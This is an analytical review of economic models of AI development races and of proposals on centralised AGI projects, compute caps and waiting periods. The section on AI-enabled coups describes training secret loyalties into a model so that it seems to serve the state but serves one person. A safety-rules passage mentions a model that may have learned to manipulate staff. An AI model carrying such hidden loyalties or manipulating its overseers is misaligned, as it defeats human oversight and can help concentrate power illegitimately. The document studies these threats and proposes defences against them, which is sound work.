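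A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

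If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, the difference between winning and a rival winning at the same level of safety. But the team is also less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

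Knowing more about capabilities makes the teams less careful. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. They rarely win, so they give up little by cutting safety. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which it will do if that is better than the s(1 − e) it gets from losing. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to Δ/e, so a narrow lead is very dangerous.

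The table gives the probability of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1. With two ignorant teams, s = 2/2 = 1 and there is no danger. With four, s = 2/4, and half of all races end in disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

Halving the enmity lowers the figures for four teams to 0, 36 and 39 per cent, so friendlier relations can help as much as removing competitors. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If µ = 4, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 3.1 per cent with four, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats three others.

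In most cases, the model supports licensing a few developers over letting everyone compete. It also gives a reason to oppose rules that make companies reveal how capable their models are, but only because it includes no regulator who could use the information. A ban is harder to assess because Armstrong and colleagues did not give a value to a world without AI. Their model has no disaster if nobody races, but it cannot show whether a ban is better than a careful race.

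In a related model, *Competitively irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will later use against each other. They can develop it even if they all care much more about surviving than about winning. In the equilibria the paper describes, they all choose the same level of restriction, even when some worry more about catastrophe than others. If that is right, a company's sincere concern about safety may make little difference to its behaviour until a rule binds its rivals too.

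### When regulation only slows innovation

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a longer race in which developers copy the strategies that do well. Some developers always follow safety procedures. Others ignore them and work k times as fast, but have a probability p of losing everything they have gained. A third group starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move.

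When the final prize is large and near, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the probability that developers who ignore safety lose the prize. If everyone ignores safety, the prize arrives k times as fast, so developers do better with everyone safe when k(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/k. But a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by k(1 − p). If developers meet the two types equally often, safe developers do better only when p > 1 − 1/(3k).

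For developers who gain 50 per cent in speed by ignoring safety, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, they choose safe development without regulation. Between the two, they choose unsafe development even though they would all be better off with safe development, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, fast, unsafe development is best for everyone in the model, and a safety rule only delays the benefits. If ignoring safety doubles their speed, regulation helps between 50 and 83 per cent. When the prize takes a long time to reach, safe strategies tend to win without regulation, and in some conditions Han and colleagues would even encourage more risk-taking.

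The model treats a 30 per cent chance of disaster as acceptable because developers lose only their winnings if one occurs. Han and colleagues found the same results in a version where the racers share the damage, but neither version counts harm to the public. If an accident could kill bystanders, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. The model is useful for showing that a safety rule can be redundant, helpful or harmful depending on the danger and on how much time precautions take, but its percentages should not guide policy on catastrophic risks.

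A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), compares punishing unsafe developers with rewarding safe ones. Punishment can slow unsafe developers down, but it can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards made development both faster and safer. This suggests that a government could combine licensing with subsidies for companies that meet its standards.

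Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This matches the risky behaviour of weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. But participants in a game do not face the consequences a company would, so the experiment is better evidence about competitive instincts than about how boards and governments make decisions.

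### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) leaves out competition and considers a society that can use AI to raise consumption by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no greater than the growth rate. Jones valued a year of life at about 6 times a year's consumption for an average American today. A 1 per cent yearly risk is therefore equivalent to an expected loss of 6 per cent, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, but a 2 per cent risk raises the loss to 12 per cent, and society should stop at once.

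In the 1 per cent case, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, consumption would have to rise 55-fold, which would take 40 years and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit declines faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when consumption is 57 per cent higher, after four and a half years and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Economists commonly use both assumptions.

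In a second version of the model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. With a coefficient of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does, because rich people gain little from more money but still gain from living longer.

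Jones found that whether caring more about the future makes people more cautious about AI depends on its medical benefits. In an extreme case where AI makes consumption infinite, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not reduce mortality. If AI does reduce mortality, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too.

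These results are about whether to use AI at a given level of risk, and Jones acknowledged that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. The calculation also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, because humanity can recover from losing a tenth of its population but not from extinction. People who hold that view should accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest.

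### Waiting to learn, sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that society learns by waiting, whereas in Jones's model it learns nothing. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

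Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose the initial probability of a disaster is 50 per cent and that, if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without one, Bayes's rule lowers the probability that it will ever come to about 27 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. The best path starts with the least dangerous sectors, and under fairly weak conditions adoption is slow at first and then speeds up.

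Acemoglu and Lensman found, surprisingly, that if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its misuse would do more harm, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. They also found that companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, the government can improve matters by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. None of the drafts in Congress or the treaty proposals has a temporary ban on particular uses as its main rule.

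The case for waiting depends on two assumptions: that adoption is hard to reverse, and that people learn about the dangers just as fast however few sectors use the technology. The first is plausible for some uses, but the second is more doubtful because many faults appear only when many people use a product. If society learns mainly from use, it would learn little during a ban, and small trials would be better. The model also fits misuse in a particular industry, such as disinformation on social media, better than it fits a system that escapes from a laboratory before any sector has adopted it.

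### Waiting for safer AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy more than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

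That number applies when the alternative is to give up superintelligence for ever, so it is little help in judging a temporary pause. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. People still die during the wait. If 1 person in 40 dies each year and the risk from AI is 20 per cent, a year's delay lowers the average person's chance of reaching a safe future by about 2 percentage points. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting also raises that chance by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk is 50 per cent, the same rate of progress raises the chance by about 5 points in the first year, and waiting for more than nine years is worthwhile.

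The following values from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the result depends on the rate of safety progress and on discounting, which means giving less weight to years of life further in the future.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | None | None |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
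| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | a hundredth | None | 29 years |
| 80% | a hundredth | 14 years | 76 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries that a successful launch would bring. If life after superintelligence were also much better, discounting could have the opposite effect, since people would be impatient for the improvement. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until developers have a highly capable system, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. This resembles a waiting period or a limit on release more than a ban on training, although developers must be able to hold the system safely during the pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

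The paper considers only people who are already alive. Someone who also counts future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all those future lives while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later, but notes that earlier work, including his own from 2003, found that even very long delays could be justified on this view. The result also depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk in the simple comparison would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in the present circumstances, abhorrent. The moral objection is serious, but it does not refute the calculation for someone who cares only about present people and accepts the assumptions about medicine.

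### Races in which safety needs resources

Timing models assume that someone can enforce the chosen delay. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

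Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but can make it safer or more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. A modest cap on compute could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. This is a reason to be careful with milder caps that leave companies competing with less compute, but not an objection to the treaty thresholds, which are low enough to stop the race completely.

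*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. It models a period of rapid progress, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to 54 per cent.

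In the race, each company spends half its compute on research to make models more capable. Gan's formula for the length of the period implies that under the common rule, each company would spend less than 0.1 per cent. Progress would then continue only because total compute doubles every six months. A research compute cap that strict would be hard to distinguish from a moratorium.

If one company adopted the same limit alone, its rivals would slow down only partway, and the risk would fall much less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm, if its rivals believe them. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, and in the model the companies still have the same reasons to race.

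Gan's most unusual result is that if every company published all its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this is not a practical argument for open weights.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that secrecy can make a race worse. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can. Gan reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Racing to the Precipice* reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy, but its teams choose their precautions only once. In a continuing race, each firm can slow down on the condition that the other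 does too, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the compute from its customers or from its work on more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options for a single company over the same 18 months. The company starts with half its compute going to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety. In the analysis, a regulator wants to reduce the risk but will not let customers lose more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or let any advance arrive more than a year late.

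In the model, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Early spending works better because what researchers learn at the start protects every later AI model. Risk does not fall further partly because safety research has diminishing returns. Doubling its share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent makes researchers learn only about a fifth faster.

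Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when the period ends. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of total compute that customers would receive afterwards. If it is more than 63.5 per cent, taking the next unit from customers now sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, and the reverse is true if it is less. At the limit of 11.5 per cent, the choice makes little difference to the total risk. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research improved on the rule that took compute only from customers by less than one percentage point.

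The result also depends on how compute is divided at the start. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, much more than the model assumes. On those figures, the public would lose less if compute were taken from capability research than if it were taken from customers, even if customers could use all the compute freed from research. A cap on research compute would then harm the public less than a rule that reduced access to existing models.

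### What the results depend on

These models can show the direction of an effect under stated assumptions. For example, if developers gain from being first and bear only part of the damage, they will go faster than they would if they could agree on a common pace. This conclusion does not depend on knowing the probability of extinction, and it supports a binding rule over a voluntary promise. But it does not show whether the rule should be a ban, a speed limit or a licence.

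The sizes of the effects are much less reliable. Jones describes the yearly extinction risks in the first model as "completely made up". Gan takes the 75 per cent risk and the 18-month period from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. Gan also had to assume that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that share. No strength of competition produces it if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent or the period is shorter than about 13 months. The difference between 18 and 69 months therefore does not measure how much competition speeds up real companies.

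The value of a pause depends most on how quickly safety is assumed to improve while capability stands still. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger from every later model. If the research removed none, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. In Bostrom's model, the best delay for a 50 per cent risk ranges from nothing to more than nine years, depending on the same kind of assumption. Researchers could get some evidence of how quickly safety would improve during a pause by checking how much of their past safety progress required access to the newest models.

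Most of these calculations leave out enforcement. In the model of safety compute, for instance, Gan assumes that the regulator can see how a company uses its chips and can make it comply. A real ban or cap would achieve less if companies could hide training runs or describe capability research as safety work.

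## One project or many: arguments about centralised control

In most of the race models, fewer competitors mean less danger, and a single developer is the extreme case. But those models cover only accidents. They leave out the main objection to giving the work to one project, which is what the winner might do with a system that works as intended.

### The case for a single project

Supporters of centralised development argue that it would end the race and reduce the number of people who can decide to take a risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) relates this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers may decide the outcome for everyone because any one of them can go ahead alone. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per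 cent. The figure would be lower if the companies used similar methods, because a flaw would then tend to appear in all of their systems or in none.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a global version. Only the consortium would be allowed to train models above a compute threshold. The paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit that MIRI's drafters chose. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs by anyone else. Later they would track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that refused to join.

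The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would attempt more powerful models only after that succeeded, and if it could not prove safety it would stop and wait for new research. Companies now sell models far more capable than GPT-4, so a consortium founded today would have to start with more dangerous systems or persuade governments to withdraw products that people already use.

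A single project also rewards states for accepting a ban and provides a way to end it. States that gave up their own frontier models would share in the consortium's discoveries, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to start with narrow scientific tools, such as those for medicine. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Scher and colleagues made a cautious, globally monitored project one of the conditions for ending the ban they proposed in 2025. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the consortium with a global compute cap, presents it as a form of democratic oversight. But world leaders and AI experts would decide when development was safe, so citizens' control would depend on how much control they have over those leaders.

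The third advantage is security. The consortium's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and promise not to do similar work elsewhere. As evidence that this can work, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and remained secret until the war was ending. Although the project hid its work from the public, it failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, its main future rival, which weakens the example. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls the many spies who passed atomic secrets to the Soviets, of whom the physicist Klaus Fuchs was perhaps the most important.

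Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Because wide membership conflicts with secrecy, they propose letting every country join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then depend on a promise to share the benefits. They do not consider whether governments would agree to any of this.

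### A project among allies

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies. Two other institutions would support the partnership. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would stop its members from selling large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three.

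The partnership would start with a pilot model and grow if that went well. Eventually, chip makers might sell their newest products only to the partnership, and private developers would get them when the next generation arrived. Belfield says this would not ban private frontier training, but the effect on a company that could not buy the necessary chips would be similar.

Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

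| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its controllers to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, and the allied project's good scores depend on the allies having real influence. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they disagreed. The threat of withdrawal would be strongest at the beginning, when the project needed Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. It would be much weaker once a powerful model was running in American data centres, where Belfield would put it.

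### Safety rules inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but asks how to make such a project safer if it does. The paper recommends seven features:

- channels for reporting dangerous capabilities and for dissent, with protection for whistleblowers
- procedures for pausing development
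- a board of technical experts with legal power to block decisions
- an internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk
- a division that follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan that limits the use of AI to do AI research

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run might have to justify the decision within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. The board would also vote before pre-training, after it, before any internal use, and before the model received new permissions. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next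 step is safe, and win more than a simple majority.

Hastings-Woodhouse based the features partly on semi-structured interviews with experts. The paper does not report how many experts took part or what they were asked, so readers cannot tell how widely the experts supported any particular feature. The precedents are easier to assess. Toyota, for example, lets any worker on a production line stop it. But a false alarm would do much more harm to a project that believed it was in a race with China than to a car factory, so the project's managers would have a strong reason to discourage false alarms.

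The paper concludes that nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for systems much more capable than today's, so following its rules would delay AGI. A government that had created the project to win a race to AGI might not accept that delay. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Centralisation could therefore speed up development as easily as slow it down. The seven features also mainly address accidents and misuse by outsiders. The paper lists an internal coup among the crises to plan for, but leaves the wider danger of concentrated power to others.

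### The case against a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, makes that danger its main objection to merging Western projects. It concludes that merging them is "probably net bad", but stresses that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks regulation could reduce that race too. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Putting all American chips into one project might give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause at the critical moment. But China might centralise as well, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also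 find it hard to stop once they were ahead. Forethought expects centralisation to intensify the race between states. This objection is much weaker against a consortium that included China, but that would be harder to create.

The security advantage is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies if it chose to. It also suggests that a single project would do more to keep models from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the resources and the motive to attack however strong the defences are.

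Centralising development would more clearly concentrate power. Without rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover wrongdoing, and the project would have no commercial reason to let anyone else use its best models. It would also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be. Its leaders could later ignore or abolish any checks and balances built into it, whereas competing companies restrain each other even without rules requiring it. A global project might be even harder to restrain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that it could become powerful compared with any single member state.

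Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why society fails to correct it.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers, police and officials, and that coups often fail because those helpers refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need their cooperation.

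The analysis describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at a developer could train secret loyalties into a model, so that it appeared to serve the army or civil service but really served one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. These could lead to a sudden takeover or help an elected leader gradually weaken courts and elections. The proposed defences include training models to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts search for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

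Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how much people refusing to cooperate has mattered in the past, and on a prediction about what AI will be able to do. If the prediction is right, a single project would make secret loyalties more dangerous because fewer outsiders could detect them. It would also make exclusive access more dangerous because no outsider would have a comparable system to resist with. Having a single project would matter less if a head of state replaced the army with machines, since a government could buy those from competing companies.

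Wide access has its own dangers. *mythos and ai enabled coups* predicts that other companies' models, and eventually open models, will gain the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment. But disrupting a state is easier than ruling it afterwards, so those who control the best systems still seem more likely to establish a permanent dictatorship than those who have ordinary ones.

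### Openness, surveillance and defence

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that publishing code and scientific results spreads the benefits of AI and makes a monopoly less likely. But it also helps followers stay close behind the leader, who may then be unable to take any precaution that takes time without being overtaken. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was more clearly desirable, because it lets outsiders help and supervise while doing less to narrow the leader's lead.

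In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might destroy the civilisation that draws it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 potential attackers. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if some level of technology would almost certainly devastate it unless it had much stronger preventive policing and global governance. The most extreme remedy he discusses is constant surveillance of everyone, which he recognises could also serve a tyrant.

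The hypothesis supports centralised control of AI only if dangerous systems become cheap to build or copy, because until then a government can monitor data centres instead of the whole population.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued instead in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that society should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not depend on a central authority. Examples are cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, more secure software and tools that help people check information. If such defences were good enough, the world could survive dangerous inventions without a global police force.

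This approach is more convincing against misuse than against loss of control. Air filters would protect people from an engineered virus whoever released it, but a superintelligent system could look for a method nobody had prepared for. Defences also take time to install in millions of buildings and computers, while an attacker may need only one that lacks them. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin considered stronger measures, including a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies. Each approval would cover either every chip or none, so no government could pause its rivals while exempting its own project.

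### Disagreements about facts and values

Much of this dispute is about facts. Buterin is more hopeful than Bostrom that defence can keep up with attack. Hausenloy and colleagues think a central project would use its freedom from competition to be careful, while Forethought doubts that a Western one would have that freedom. Some of these questions will become easier to answer. For example, researchers can test how often auditors find a secret loyalty deliberately trained into a model.

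The choice between one project and many depends most on how dangerous uncontrolled AI is. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues unintended goals) below 10 per cent, and say that a much greater danger could outweigh the risks of concentrated power. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent might accept their whole analysis of coups and still want a single project.

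People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to centralise development. Suppose a single project lowered the chance of extinction from 10 to 7 per cent but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1 to 5 per cent. The project would be worthwhile only to someone who considered the dictatorship less than three-quarters as bad as extinction, and no experiment can settle that comparison. Bostrom's paper on openness adds the question of how to weigh the interests of present people against those of future generations, which also affects how long a pause should last.

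### Arrangements between one and many

A government could license a few developers and have outsiders audit them. In Belfield's plan for national regulation, a developer would eventually need approval before a frontier training run, and auditors would check how data centres used their chips. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve any training run expected to produce a significantly more capable model. Companies could still notice each other's misconduct, but none could race ahead without permission. However, dividing development among a few companies may not disperse power very much. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the views of 272 experts, imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance.

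A project could also share the benefits of a model without sharing its weights. Belfield's partnership could let people in every member country use its models through a central server. Forethought suggests a project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and must let many companies adapt and sell models nearly as capable as its best. This would protect the weights from theft while spreading most of the economic gains. But whoever runs the server can switch it off, so a country whose hospitals depended on a foreign model would benefit from AI while having little power over it.

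Separation of powers deals with that problem more directly, by giving the rights to build, approve and inspect AI to different institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, treating AI as a fourth kind of actor in society. A government can separate builders from inspectors without accepting that view of AI. The proposal covers only liberal democracies, so it offers little help with an agreement that includes China.

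Belfield describes a technical version in which chips would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. This would give each party a veto that its partners could not remove simply by changing a policy. The protection would fail if anyone found a way around the lock or built chips without it.

### What this means for bans and licences

A strict ban needs an enforcer that can inspect data centres, restrict chips and punish violations in many countries. Critics fear that such a body could abuse its power. Supporters can reply that inspectors do not have to own what they inspect, as the IAEA checks nuclear material but has no nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty follows this model, since it bans frontier training and exempts no project. The danger is greater when the same institution enforces the ban and runs the only exempt project, as Hausenloy and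 colleagues' consortium might. A ban without exemptions is safer in this respect, although it gives up more of the benefits. In each of Buterin's nine informal Twitter polls, a majority chose a ten-year delay over a monopoly by a single group, though his respondents are probably more suspicious of central authority than most people.

Licensing has a different problem, regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each firm has much more at stake than each member of the public. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. Large AI companies could support requiring tests that newcomers cannot afford. A regulator would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it supervised, or from organisations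 that work for them.

Belfield answers that a high compute threshold would affect only a few very rich companies, for which the cost of compliance would be small compared with the cost of training. That is a good reply while the threshold stays high, but Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs as algorithms improved, and each reduction would bring in smaller firms that found compliance harder. A government could limit the damage by paying evaluators from a common fund and publishing the reasons for each decision. A ban would not avoid capture entirely either, because companies would lobby for exemptions.

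Without any limits, power would go to whoever leads. Opponents of regulation reply that competitors and open models will catch up, and the gap between open and closed models gives some evidence of how quickly. But past gaps are a poor guide if the leader can use its best AI for research nobody else can match. Forethought thinks governments could prevent a decisive lead through outside oversight, a duty to offer cheap access to models close to the best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. All three are restrictions, so people who reject a single project because they fear concentrated power still have a reason to want some limits on the leading company.

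## How much delay each rule would buy: simulated slowdowns

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), published a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed several rules that could do this. This forecasting group, whose example Gan used in the race model, has since simulated how long some of these rules would delay the most capable systems.

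### Four ways to slow down

To enforce a research compute cap, a regulator has to know how much of each company's compute goes to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute used for each purpose. An outside auditor would check these figures. The cap would cover experiments on algorithms and data, the training of better models, any internal use of AI that helps with this work, and projects that improve both safety and capability. In their example, a company without a cap uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capability. Under a 20 per cent cap, it uses about half to serve customers and 22 per cent to monitor for misuse and do research that does not improve capability.

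The August proposal used minimum shares instead. A company might have to use 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. Auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because few companies would want to give their rivals research that improves capability.

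A waiting period would delay a company's use of its new model for AI research without reducing its research compute. If a company finished a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would let it sell the model immediately, but its researchers would have to use older models until 30 April to write code and design experiments for the next one. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months. If the wait covered only internal use, outside firms could still buy the new model and do AI research with it.

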